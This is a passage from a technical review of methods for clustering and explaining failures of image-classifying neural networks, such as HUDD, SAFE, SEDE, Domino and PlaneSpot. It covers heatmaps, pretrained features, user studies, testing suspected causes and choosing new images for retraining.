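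This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The only causes planted in the gaze and eye networks affected the whole image, yet HUDD's heatmaps still covered 96% of them on average when clustered with UMAP and DBSCAN. Heavy blur removes fine detail everywhere, so it may shift relevance to similar neurons in all blurred images. How well heatmaps handle whole-image faults seems to depend on the network and the rest of the pipeline.

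A heatmap also shows only what contributed to the output. When a hidden eye causes an error, the heatmap can't highlight the missing eye, so it assigns relevance to whatever the network used instead. In one head-pose example, relevance was concentrated on the mouth and part of the nose. An engineer who saw only the heatmap might suspect the mouth, although the problem could be elsewhere in the face.

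Pretrained features have the opposite weakness, because they describe everything visible, whether or not the network under test used it. For example, a network might fail on twenty pictures of heads turned to the left, ten because one eye is hidden and ten because teeth are visible. If pose dominates the feature vectors, all twenty may end up in one cluster, and an engineer who sees the shared pose may never notice the teeth. HUDD found the clusters with white teeth, but nobody has reported whether SAFE groups those images too.

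Planted causes are a poor test of this weakness, because images that fail for different planted reasons nearly always look different. A harder test would use pairs of causes that look similar but affect different parts of the network. The higher purity of heatmaps on failures that were not planted hints that they might do better on such a test.

The results for the two networks that process real photographs are another hint, but there are no known causes to check them against. SAFE found 2 clusters in the eyeglasses photographs and HUDD found 14. On the traffic signs, SAFE found 9 and HUDD found 20. HUDD may have separated causes that SAFE merged, or it may have split the same causes into more clusters. Only people who know the images could determine which, by inspecting the clusters.

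### Other white-box methods

A simpler white-box option is to cluster the activations of the network under test. This requires access to the network but no relevance formulas, and the activations reflect the features the network has learned. The HUDD paper mentions earlier work that clusters such activations with HDBSCAN to select a smaller test set, and proposes trying the same method to find root causes. The comparison of 99 pipelines did not include plain activations, which would have shown how much of HUDD's performance depends on LRP.

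Feature-guided analysis also works on activations but starts from characteristics that people have already named. Engineers label images by whether each has, say, a visible lane marking. A learning algorithm, typically a decision tree, then produces a rule that the characteristic is present when the activations of certain neurons are above or below certain values. Engineers can check the rule on new images and see whether the network's errors occur where the rule holds.

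This gives a more precise description than a cluster does, but somebody has to think of the characteristic first. The HUDD paper makes the same objection to decision trees over activations in general, since they cannot be used to find patterns in causes that nobody knows yet. Clustering could supply candidate characteristics. If a cluster suggests that hidden eyes cause failures, an engineer could label which test images have hidden eyes and then look for neurons that respond to them.

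Some white-box tools try to locate the defect inside the network. AI-Lancet finds the neurons that respond to the misleading region of an image, then flips or fine-tunes them. MODE searches for faulty neurons layer by layer and selects images for retraining. Attaoui and colleagues point out that these tools do not identify the situations in which the network fails, so they cannot replace clustering in a safety analysis. A team with full access to the network may want both, since clustering does not locate faulty neurons.

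### Choosing between them

For most teams, VGG-16 features with UMAP and DBSCAN are the better starting point because they run in minutes and miss fewer rare causes of error. Only they work on a network bought from a supplier, and they are safer for networks that output positions or angles.

Heatmaps are worth the effort when a team controls a standard classifier and its black-box clusters are hard to interpret, for example because every cluster shows one head pose and nothing else. The team should combine HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN instead of the original hierarchical clustering. Heatmaps are also useful when an engineer suspects that the network relies on the wrong part of the image, since pretrained features contain no information about which part the network uses.

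A team could also apply heatmaps to a single suspicious cluster. A cluster of 60 images has 1,770 pairs to compare, so computing the distances would take seconds instead of hours. If the heatmaps fall into two clear groups, the cluster may contain two causes that look alike. None of the 99 pipelines includes this two-stage approach, so an engineer should first try it on a cluster whose causes are already known.

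## Naming the cause a cluster suggests, and testing it

Clustering groups failing images but doesn't explain the failures. An engineer has to look at each cluster, describe what its images share, and judge how dangerous that situation would be on the road. The description is a hypothesis about what causes the network's errors, and it can be wrong even if it fits every image in the cluster.

### Inspecting the clusters

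Attaoui and colleagues suggest causes for several of SAFE's clusters. These include the hidden eyes, the borderline poses that the training set lacked and the missing gaze class described earlier. They also show a gaze cluster of unlikely face positions, which they attribute to their limited control over the simulator.

These descriptions need different responses. Drivers often turn their heads far enough to hide an eye, so a system that watches for distraction may need a countermeasure such as a second camera. The missing class requires a new output. The unlikely face positions lower the measured accuracy but may pose no hazard, because no real driver would show them. The clusters contain only test images, so to check for a gap in the training set, the engineer has to count the training images that show the pose.

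Descriptions also need precise wording. Attaoui and colleagues write in one place that one of the hidden-eye clusters lacks the right eye and in another that it concerns the left, perhaps because they switch between the driver's viewpoint and the camera's. They also use "borderline" for poses in which part of the face is hidden, but a reader could take it to mean the border between two classes. A network that fails at a class border has a different problem from one that fails when part of the face is hidden, and the two happen at different angles. In their list of unsafe values, the horizontal class borders are 10 degrees either side of straight ahead, while part of the face disappears at about 29 degrees in one direction and 21 in the other.

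Attaoui and colleagues estimate the cost of inspection by assuming that an engineer looks at five images per cluster.

| Network | Clusters | Images to inspect | Share of failing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 25 | 125 | 2.24% |
| Eyes open or closed | 26 | 130 | 26.15% |
| Head pose | 24 | 120 | 7.99% |
| Face landmarks | 64 | 320 | 20.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 2 | 10 | 1.22% |
| Traffic signs | 9 | 45 | 1.93% |

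The figures are medians of ten runs, except for the face-landmark network, which had one. The share of failing images is a poor measure of the work involved. Inspecting the eye network's clusters takes about as long as inspecting the gaze network's, and the eye network's share is higher only because it has far fewer failures. The estimate leaves out the noise points and the time needed to agree on a description. UMAP with DBSCAN would also take more work, because it often produces several clusters for each cause.

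### The user study

The assumption that five images are enough comes from a questionnaire. Attaoui and colleagues recruited 19 PhD students in Luxembourg and Ottawa and gave each student three sets, with 5, 10 and 15 images. Each set came from a different cluster and a different network (gaze, eyes or head pose). The students chose what the images had in common from a list of sentences such as "The eyes are abnormally open", which also included "None of the above".

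With 5 images, 17 of the 19 students (89%) answered correctly, compared with 16 (84%) with 10 images and 14 (74%) with 15. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 1 for 5 images against 10, and p = 0.4 for 5 against 15). Attaoui and colleagues conclude that 5 images are no worse than a larger number.

That conclusion is too strong for a study of 19 people. For 17 right answers out of 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 99%, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference in either direction. The test also treats the three sets of answers as coming from separate groups, although the same students gave all of them. The results for single networks are weaker still, since each is based on roughly five to eight answers.

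The researchers suggest that larger sets are harder because they are more tiring and more likely to contain stray images. Arithmetic supports the second explanation. If 90% of a cluster's images share a characteristic, five random images will all show it 59% of the time, but fifteen will only 21% of the time. Someone looking for a feature common to every image will often find none or settle on the wrong one.

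Small sets have the opposite problem, because their images can share a characteristic by chance. A characteristic present in half of all images, such as short hair, will appear in all five images of a set about 3% of the time. With ten unrelated characteristics that are each this common, the chance that at least one appears in all five is 27%. For a set of ten images, the chance that at least one appears in all ten is about 1%. An engineer could therefore form a description from five images and then check it against another ten, accepting a few exceptions.

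The checklist also made the task easier than real inspection, because recognising "the pupil is mostly under the eyelid" in a list is much easier than thinking of it, and an engineer with a new product has no such list. The list covered only the parameter values that the researchers already considered unsafe, so a student who noticed visible teeth could not have said so. An answer counted as right if it matched the unsafe value associated with the cluster. The study therefore tested whether people can see what the images in a cluster have in common, but did not test whether that characteristic caused the failures.

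### Why a shared characteristic may explain nothing

Clustering the failures alone shows what they have in common, but explaining them requires finding what distinguishes them from the successes. Suppose a network fails on 500 of 5,000 test images, and one cluster contains 40 failing images of drivers in sunglasses. An engineer might name sunglasses as the cause, but 400 of the 4,500 correctly classified images also show sunglasses.

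| | Wrong | Right | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 40 | 400 | 9.1% |
| No sunglasses | 460 | 4,100 | 10.1% |
| All images | 500 | 4,500 | 10.0% |

The network does slightly better with sunglasses than without them, so sunglasses alone explain nothing. A cluster shows how common sunglasses are among failures, while a safety analysis needs to know how common failures are among drivers with sunglasses. Bayes' rule connects the two:

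P(failure | sunglasses) = P(sunglasses | failure) × P(failure) / P(sunglasses)

Here that is 0.08 × 0.10 / 0.088, or about 0.09. The denominator, the share of all images with sunglasses, is missing when the clustering algorithm receives only failures.

Such clusters are likely to be common. If the network failed at random on 10% of its images, about 44 of the 440 sunglasses pictures would be among the failures. Pretrained features respond strongly to sunglasses, so those 44 pictures could easily form a dense group, which DBSCAN would report as a cluster even though the network had no systematic weakness. The high variance reductions in the comparison of SAFE and HUDD don't rule this out, because they compare each cluster only with the other failures, not with successes.

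The table does not completely rule out sunglasses as a cause. Suppose 50 of the 440 sunglasses pictures also show a turned head, and the network fails on 35 of those. The failure rate is then 70% for the combination but only 1.3% for the other sunglasses pictures. The engineer would then need the failure rate for turned heads without sunglasses. If it is also about 70%, the turned head explains the failures.

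### Comparing failure rates on new images

The simplest way to test a suspected cause is to write down a description of it, collect new images that fit the description, and compare the network's failure rate on them with its rate on similar images that do not fit. The images should be new because an engineer can always adjust a description to fit failures they have already seen. Whoever decides which images fit should not know which ones the network got wrong. Where possible, the comparison should stay within one class, because some classes are harder than others.

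Small samples can mislead here too. If the overall failure rate is 10%, a sample of 40 images with a harmless characteristic will contain at least 8 failures, double the expected number, about 4% of the time. An engineer who tested 20 harmless characteristics this way would have a better than even chance of "confirming" at least one. A promising result is therefore worth checking with a second sample or a stricter threshold.

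Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, used CLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text, to help find unlabelled images that fit a description. They ranked the images of a class by similarity to a phrase, looked through the closest ones, and kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the network's accuracy on those images with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the class. This saves a lot of labelling, but the images closest to a phrase are likely to be clear examples, and the network may do worse on unclear ones.

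### Changing one property at a time

A higher failure rate still leaves the cause uncertain if two properties tend to occur together. For example, drivers wear sunglasses in strong sun, which also casts hard shadows, so a network that fails because of the shadows will fail more often on drivers with sunglasses. The engineer can separate the two with an intervention, changing only the suspected property in the picture and running the network again.

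The experiments with planted causes added a property, blur or darkness, to images that the network had classified correctly. To test a suspected cause, the engineer should also remove the property from failing images. If adding sunglasses to 200 pictures turns 18 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones, the network makes 14 more errors overall. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

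Editing a photograph can introduce artefacts, and the network may react to a hard edge around the glasses rather than to the glasses themselves. To help detect this, the engineer makes a control edit by drawing a shape of the same size and darkness on the driver's forehead or on the headrest, and checks whether the network fails just as often. If an edit changes the correct answer, the engineer must also update the label. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) lists the ability to produce such altered images among the assumptions that restrict where a method can be used.

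A simulator avoids most of these problems because it redraws the whole picture. For the ambiguous "borderline" poses, the engineer could keep the same face and lighting and turn the head one degree at a time. If failures peak at 10 degrees, the class border is probably the cause. If they begin between 20 and 30 degrees, the cause is more likely a hidden part of the face, which the engineer can check by covering one eye while the head faces straight ahead. The engineer can also test whether images share a cause by retraining the network on part of a cluster and seeing whether accuracy on the rest improves. Researchers use this idea when they count faults.

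### SEDE: rules over simulator settings

SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) automates much of this work. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues introduced it in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) for teams that train a network on simulated images and test it on real ones. They were concerned that an engineer might notice that every face in a cluster is turned left but miss that the light also comes from a particular angle. SEDE outputs a logical expression over simulator settings, such as a head turned by more than 60 degrees and an illumination angle above 45 degrees.

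The method starts from HUDD's clusters of real failing images and runs three searches for each cluster. All three use genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate a population of simulator settings and keep those that score best.

1. A search called PaiR looks for simulated images that belong to the cluster but differ from one another as much as possible.
2. A second search looks for images that belong to the cluster and also make the network fail.
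3. A third search looks for images that are similar to the failing ones but that the network handles correctly.

A rule-learning algorithm called PART then derives expressions that separate the failing images from the correct ones.

The first search is meant to remove accidental similarities. Without pressure towards variety, a genetic algorithm might produce only blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, and the rule would mention eye colour even though eye colour has no effect on the output. The third search supplies the comparison missing from the sunglasses example. If people in close neighbours of the failing images also wear sunglasses, and the network handles those images correctly, sunglasses cannot separate the two groups and should not appear in the rule.

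Fahmy and colleagues report that, for three head-pose and face-landmark networks from IEE, the expressions identify parts of the input space where accuracy drops by up to 80%. That figure is the maximum, so a typical expression may describe a much smaller drop. The expressions are still more useful for safety analysis than a folder of pictures, because an engineer can estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far in that light.

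SEDE needs access to the network's internals because it relies on HUDD. In principle, SAFE's clusters could replace HUDD's, with distances in the pretrained feature space guiding the search. SEDE also needs a simulator whose images resemble the real ones, and its rules can include only properties that the simulator controls, so they could not have described the almond-shaped eyes in HUDD's clusters, for example. An expression learned from images found by the search also needs a final check on randomly generated ones, because the search is designed to reach unusual settings.

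### Grouping failures and successes together

A slice is a group of images that share a characteristic, and slice discovery methods look for slices on which a network does unusually badly. Their input is a labelled test set that includes images the network classified correctly as well as those it got wrong. Most methods place all the images in a feature space, as SAFE does with the failures, but also use the errors when forming groups.

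A simple approach is to add the network's loss to each image's feature vector and cluster as usual. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, found that this often fails, probably because one number among hundreds hardly affects the distances. Their method, also called Domino, handles the errors separately from the features. It is a black-box method because it needs only predictions from the network.

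Domino computes a CLIP vector for each image and, if the vectors are long, reduces them to 128 dimensions with PCA. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image comes from one of several hidden slices. Each slice j has a typical position and spread in the feature space, a distribution of true labels, and a distribution of predicted labels. Domino looks for the slices that maximise

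Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in slice j, zᵢ is the feature vector of image i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the network's prediction. The fitting algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each image is to belong to each slice, then updates the slices to match those estimates.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Suppose that a head-pose network classifies a head turned left as straight. In an ordinary slice, the network predicts "straight" for 10% of the images, and in a problem slice it does so for 60%. The slices have the same size and the same mix of true labels, but the picture's appearance fits the ordinary slice 100 times better. The odds in favour of the ordinary slice are

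100 × (0.1 / 0.6)^γ

With γ = 1, the odds are about 17 to 1 in favour of the ordinary slice, so the image joins it. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues use, the odds are about 600,000 to 1 in favour of the problem slice. Such a high value makes more sense in 128 dimensions, where differences in appearance can change the odds by far more than a factor of 100. The researchers advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the network does not do badly on them.

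Domino fits 25 slices and returns those in which the distributions of true and predicted labels differ most. This score can miss a slice that consists entirely of errors. If a network mistakes "left" for "right" as often as "right" for "left", both distributions in such a slice could be half left and half right. Domino reduces this risk by starting each slice from a single combination of true and predicted label, such as left heads classified as right, so a slice usually contains one kind of error.

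### How well Domino finds known slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a data set, a trained network and a known problem slice. Most used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays, and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Some slices had few training examples (rare slices), some had many wrong training labels (noisy-label slices), and the rest broke a pattern the network had learned to rely on, such as birds appearing against the sky (correlation slices).

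Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the groups that matched no known slice may also have been real weaknesses that the researchers had not labelled. The main measure was the share of a group's ten highest-ranked images that belonged to the known slice, so a group could score well while leaving out most of the slice.

For photographs with rare and noisy-label slices, the mixture model scored 0.64 on this measure, about twice as high as the next best method. On correlation slices it did worse than a confusion matrix, which sorts the images by true and predicted label. If a network has learned to associate sky with birds, for example, the images it wrongly labels "bird" are mostly empty skies, so the matrix already groups them together. An engineer should therefore check the confusion matrix before running anything more complicated.

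The experiment also supports the black-box approach of using pretrained features instead of the tested network's internals. With the mixture model unchanged, CLIP vectors and those of BiT, a large network trained only on images, performed equally well on trained photograph classifiers. Both scored nearly 15 points higher than the tested network's final-layer activations. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, presumably because a network that relies on the sky has to represent it.

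### PlaneSpot and a stricter test

Plumb and colleagues took the opposite approach with PlaneSpot, a white-box method that uses the tested network's own activations. It works on one class at a time. It reduces the activations to two dimensions with scvis, a method from cell biology, and adds the network's confidence in the correct class as a third. Because there are only two other dimensions, they are unlikely to outweigh the confidence value. A standard mixture model then groups the images, and PlaneSpot ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

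To evaluate it, the researchers created pictures of simple shapes and deliberately mislabelled some combinations in the training data, such as squares that appear with circles. They considered a group relevant to a weakness only if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that weakness, and they counted the weakness as found only if the relevant groups together contained at least 80% of its images. This is stricter than the coverage measure in the planted-cause experiments, which ignored how many images a pipeline left out. They repeated the test on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

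| Method | Shapes: weaknesses found | Shapes: groups matching no weakness | COCO: weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Spotlight searches the feature space for regions of high loss, and Barlow uses a decision tree. All four methods did much worse on photographs despite the easier thresholds, which is a reason to distrust results from artificial pictures. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is about as large as the uncertainty in the two figures. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a network had one broadly defined weakness, but worse when it had several.

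The methods found fewer weaknesses as the number per network grew from one to three, often because they merged two weaknesses into one group. Real networks may have many more than three. Mislabelled training images produce unusually sharp weaknesses, and Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that naturally occurring weaknesses may behave differently.

Including pictures the network got right does not fully solve the sunglasses problem, either. Plumb and colleagues describe a network that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that searches for high error may return only the other 10%, and a person who inspects that group will conclude that the network always fails on zebras with people. Domino with a high γ seems especially prone to this, because it can separate two nearly identical pictures if the network got one right and the other wrong.

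### Whether people reach the right conclusion

Johnson and colleagues tested the whole process, from the group of images to its description to the network's behaviour. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each class they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random sets of images the network got wrong. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, 20 images at a time, and described in their own words where the network did badly.

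The researchers then checked the descriptions on a new sample of images, using the CLIP search described above. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on matching images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the class. They left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
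|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random failures was statistically significant for correctness. The baseline of 35% is surprisingly high. Perhaps people can guess from experience that small or partly hidden objects are difficult to classify. A tool deserves credit only for what it adds to such guesses. Domino scored higher than PlaneSpot here but lower in the tests by Plumb and colleagues, so the method that recovers more of a known weakness may not be the one that better helps a person describe a weakness.

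The most important result for cluster inspection is that the number of images matching a description had almost no relation to whether the description was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement). Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. In this study, a group that looked coherent was therefore no more trustworthy than a messy one. Purity and silhouette are both higher for groups whose images look alike, so they may be equally poor guides to whether an engineer will draw the right conclusion.

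People also disagreed. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For example, all three wrote that the network did badly on broccoli on pizza for one PlaneSpot group. For 30% of the groups, each student gave a different answer. Johnson and colleagues suggest treating this disagreement as an advantage, since it gives a team several candidate explanations to discuss. The team still has to test them, because at most a few will be right.

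These results should make engineers cautious about the 89% in the SAFE study. The students in that study chose from a list, and the researchers marked their answers against the contents of the cluster. Johnson's students wrote their own descriptions, which the researchers marked against the network's behaviour on other images. Nobody seems to have tested SAFE's clusters this way. The simulated data sets would make it easy, because the settings of every image are known, including the images the network classified correctly.

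The study was small, with 15 students and five classes, and the 136 descriptions are less independent than the statistical tests assume because each student supplied up to 12. Several students asked for more images to check their ideas. Johnson and colleagues propose tools that retrieve counterexamples, which are images that fit the description but that the network classifies correctly. In the sunglasses example, such a tool would have found some of the 400 pictures the network classified correctly within a few minutes of use.

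### Automatic descriptions

Domino can also automatically suggest a description of each slice. It averages the CLIP vectors of the slice's images and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, much as Alblas and colleagues did with dog breeds. Then, from thousands of candidate phrases, it returns the one whose CLIP vector is closest to the result. For everyday photographs, the candidates were 10,000 common words from Wikipedia, each placed in the template "a photo of". For portraits, a language model produced the candidates by filling in templates about people.

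Domino's top suggestion was the exact name of the known slice, or a synonym, for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of noisy-label slices. The name or a synonym was among the top ten suggestions for 49% to 57%. A list of ten suggestions would therefore help an engineer, but a single suggestion is more often wrong than right. Domino can only return phrases from its list. To suggest "left eye hidden behind the nose", it would need that phrase in the list already, and CLIP would have to represent the phrase well, which is doubtful for car-cabin camera images. For chest X-rays, the researchers had to train their own image-and-text encoder on radiology reports.

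Large language models can write new descriptions instead of choosing from a list. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this on text questions that other language models had answered wrongly. They used two measures that also apply to images. Coverage is the share of all errors that fit a pattern (a different meaning from coverage in the planted-cause experiments). The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right ones that do. In the sunglasses example, coverage is 40/500, or 8%, and the error ratio is 40/400, or 0.1. The ratio for the whole test set is 0.11, so the pattern would be useless as a warning.

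The researchers treated question types with an error ratio of at least 0.5 as known failure patterns and tested whether four methods could recover them. One method gave GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they shared. Another, D5, also supplied correctly answered questions for contrast. IntegrAI first clustered the questions, then had a language model describe each cluster and refined the description using similar questions from outside the cluster. A fourth method used overlapping clusters.

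Results were mixed when another language model scored how well the descriptions matched the known patterns (higher is better). For GPT-3.5's errors on mathematics questions, the simple prompt scored 4.47, D5 2.93 and IntegrAI 2.40. The method with overlapping clusters scored 4.53 on mathematics but only 1.67 on health questions. No method did especially well at describing GPT-4o's errors on a set of school mathematics problems, even though there was only one known pattern to find.

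Surprisingly, D5, which saw the successes, usually did worse than the prompt that saw only failures. But the scores measure how many known patterns a method recovers, so a method can score well while also listing patterns that do not exist. Comparing failures with successes should help mainly by removing those false patterns. Stringham and colleagues worked with text and with models that are now old, so their scores cannot be applied to images, but the work could be divided in the same way. A vision-language model could compare a cluster with correctly classified images of the same class and propose several descriptions. The engineer would then measure the failure rate for each description on new images, preferably found with a different encoder, since a model that misses a half-closed eyelid when describing a picture may also miss it when searching for more.

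## Choosing images for retraining

When a network lacks training images of some situation, the usual remedy is to collect more and retrain. New images are often easy to collect, but people have to label them. SAFE therefore uses the clusters to decide which new images to label. The pool of new, unlabelled images is called the improvement set, and the images SAFE picks from it are called the unsafe set.

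This step uses the clusters directly, so an engineer can run it without first inspecting them to identify what caused the errors. Skipping the inspection saves time, but the engineer may then pay for labels that cannot help, as with the class missing from the gaze network.

### How SAFE selects images

SAFE represents the new images like the failing ones, using VGG-16 features reduced with PCA. The engineer has to reuse the PCA fitted to the failing images, because a new fit would have different axes and make the distances between new and failing images meaningless. Selection and retraining then take five steps.

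1. Assign each new image to the cluster of its nearest core point, a failing test image in a dense region.
2. Calculate N, the total number of images to select.
3. Divide N among the clusters in proportion to the number of new images assigned to each.
4. Within each cluster, sort the new images by distance to their nearest core point and take the closest ones until the cluster's share is used up.
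5. Label the selected images, add them to the original training set and retrain the network.

Keeping the old images in the training set protects accuracy in situations that the network already handles. The budget is

N = test-set size × selection factor × (1 − accuracy)

The selection factor lies between 0 and 1, and Attaoui and colleagues set it to 0.3. Test-set size times error rate is the number of failing test images, so N is 30% of the failures. For the eye network, 4,232 × 0.3 × 0.1197 is about 152, and the reported number is 153.

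The worked example for the head-pose network does not fit the formula. It seems to use the eye network's accuracy (88.03%), improvement set (4,103 images) and unsafe set (154 images). The paper's results table lists 438 selected images for head pose, while the formula predicts 474. Differences between training runs could explain the gap.

The image counts for the face-landmark network are harder to explain. The formula predicts 466 images, but SAFE selected 659 and HUDD 502. SAFE's result for that network therefore depends on 31% more labelled images than HUDD's.

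### How HUDD's selection differs

According to *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, HUDD assigns a new image to the cluster that contains the nearest failing test image, measured by heatmap distance. Attaoui and colleagues instead write that HUDD uses the centre of each cluster, which works badly if a cluster is long or curved. The nearest-image rule can follow a cluster of any shape, so the ability to handle curved clusters probably does not explain SAFE's better results.

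The two methods also divide the budget differently. Suppose that two clusters contain 80 and 20 failing test images, and that the budget is 30 new images. HUDD divides the budget in proportion to the failing test images, so it selects 24 images for the first cluster and 6 for the second. SAFE divides it in proportion to the number of new images nearest to each cluster. If 100 are nearest to the first and 900 to the second, it selects 3 and 27. SAFE assigns every new image to a cluster, including those the network already classifies correctly, so a large group of correctly classified images can take up most of the budget.

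HUDD then duplicates images at random until every cluster has as many as the largest one, which gives rare causes the same weight as common ones. For the head-pose network, this turned 481 selected images into 697, or 41 for each of 17 clusters. Attaoui and colleagues say SAFE follows HUDD's retraining process, but they do not make clear whether it also duplicates images.

The paper on the finished tool adds to the confusion. Attaoui and colleagues say that the selected images are "uniformly distributed" across clusters, which suggests the same number from each, and their diagram shows SAFE choosing the images closest to each cluster's centre. Anyone who relies on the tool should check how the code selects them.

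### Accuracy before and after retraining

Attaoui and colleagues compared SAFE with HUDD and with two baselines that ignore the clusters. For each baseline, they labeled a random sample of the improvement set, equal in size to HUDD's unsafe set. They retrained on the whole sample in one baseline and on only the images that the network got wrong in the other. In both, they duplicated images to match the size of HUDD's balanced set. They repeated each experiment ten times.

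| Network | Before | Random images | Random, errors only | HUDD | SAFE | Random gain as a share of SAFE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 95.77% | 96.23% | 96.74% | None |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 91.65% | 94.41% | 96.29% | 52% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.30% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% | 87% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 72.02% | 75.23% | 79.17% | 84% |
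| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 92.63% | 93.03% | 93.47% | 94% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 96.63% | 97.04% | 97.14% | 96% |

The errors-only figures for gaze and eyeglasses come from the HUDD paper because the SAFE paper's figure for gaze (95.23%) contradicts its own text, and its figure for eyeglasses (97.04%) repeats HUDD's result. The other HUDD and baseline figures are identical in the two papers, so Attaoui and colleagues probably reused the earlier runs. Small differences in set-up could therefore have affected the comparison.

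SAFE had the highest accuracy on all six networks. Its lead over HUDD was statistically significant on all but the eyeglasses network, where the difference was 0.1 points (p = 0.22). But on four networks, random images gave at least 84% of SAFE's gain. Head-pose accuracy rose by 25.51 points with SAFE and by 22.23 with random images, so choosing the images by cluster added only about 3 points.

A difference of a few percentage points can still matter. After retraining, the eye network had an error rate of 7.67% with random images and 3.71% with SAFE, so selection roughly halved the remaining errors. On the head-pose network, selection removed about a tenth of the remaining errors. The gaze network got slightly worse with random images and improved only with HUDD and SAFE.

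Attaoui and colleagues also compare SAFE's 97.14% on eyeglasses with 89% for MODE, the white-box tool that searches for faulty neurons. This comparison is weak evidence for clustering, since retraining on random images reached 96.67%.

### Extra data or extra training

Even the gain from random images may come from extra training rather than from the images themselves. Retraining starts from the existing weights and runs the training process again, on the old data as well as the new. The eyeglasses network classified only 83.67% of its own training images correctly, which suggests that the researchers had stopped training too early. Adding 258 random photographs to 7,916 old ones seems unlikely to explain a rise of more than 12 points.

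The head-pose results support the same conclusion. On average, the network got only 12.7 of the 481 randomly sampled images wrong. The errors-only baseline duplicated those few images about 55 times each, and accuracy still rose from 44.07% to 66.73%, slightly more than with all 481. Either those images were extraordinarily useful or much of the gain came from the additional training.

The 12.7 is surprising because it implies an error rate of 2.6% in the improvement set, compared with 56% in the test set, and the budget formula assumes that the two rates are similar. If the figure is right, the pool of 4,700 images contained only about 124 failures, so at least 314 of the 438 images in SAFE's "unsafe set" would be ones the network already classified correctly.

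A simple control would separate the effect of the new images from that of additional training. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) compares networks retrained on old and new images with one retrained on the old images alone, all for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The HUDD and SAFE experiments lack this control. Their comparison with networks retrained on random images is still useful, because those networks also had additional training, but the total gains overstate what the new images contributed.

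### The test set that steers the selection

SAFE looks for new images that resemble the failing test images, and the researchers then measure accuracy on the same test set. They never train on the test images, which would be worse, but the comparison still favours SAFE and HUDD over random selection, which doesn't use the test set. The bias therefore affects the margin that is meant to show the value of clustering.

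Attaoui and colleagues say they aim to improve accuracy on the test set because they assume it represents real-world scenarios. The gaze network has 132,630 test images, so a new test set would probably contain much the same failures. The eye network, where selection halved the errors, has only 506 failures in about 26 clusters, and some of those small clusters may reflect peculiarities of the sample.

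According to the HUDD paper, all the test images for the head-pose and face-landmark networks show one simulated face, while the improvement set shows two others. The new images closest to the test failures may just be those of the face that looks more like the test face. Retraining on them would then improve accuracy more for the test face than for other drivers.

A separate final test set, not used to find failures or select images, would show whether SAFE still beats random selection. For head pose, this set should contain new faces. It would not show whether the gain came from new data or extra training, and it would miss failures in situations that are also absent from the set.

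In their comparison of 15 ways to select test images, Zhang and colleagues retrain on the selected images and measure accuracy on the rest of the test set. This avoids measuring on training images, but each method is then scored on a different set. Suppose that a network fails on 100 of 1,000 images and each method selects 80. A method that selects 80 failures leaves 20 among the other 920 images, so accuracy there can rise by at most 2.2 points. Random selection leaves about 92 failures, so accuracy can rise by about 10 points, and the better method could appear worse. Using the same final test set for every method avoids this problem.

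Zhang and colleagues also report that other metrics outperformed those designed to guide retraining, and that results varied considerably with the labelling budget. An engineer should therefore test a selection method at the budget the team will use.

### Redundant images and missing causes

The images closest to core points may be nearly identical. Suppose SAFE has to select four images for a cluster with two core points, A and B. If four new images lie within 0.2 of A and the nearest one to B is 0.5 away, SAFE selects the four near A. Attaoui and colleagues assume that the selected images follow the shape of the cluster, but the sorting step does not ensure this. With video, the engineer might label four successive frames of the same driver.

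One remedy is to take images from around each core point in turn. Another is to skip any image that is too close to one already selected. With either method, the selected images may be further from the known failures, so the minimum distance between selected images should be just large enough to exclude near-duplicates.

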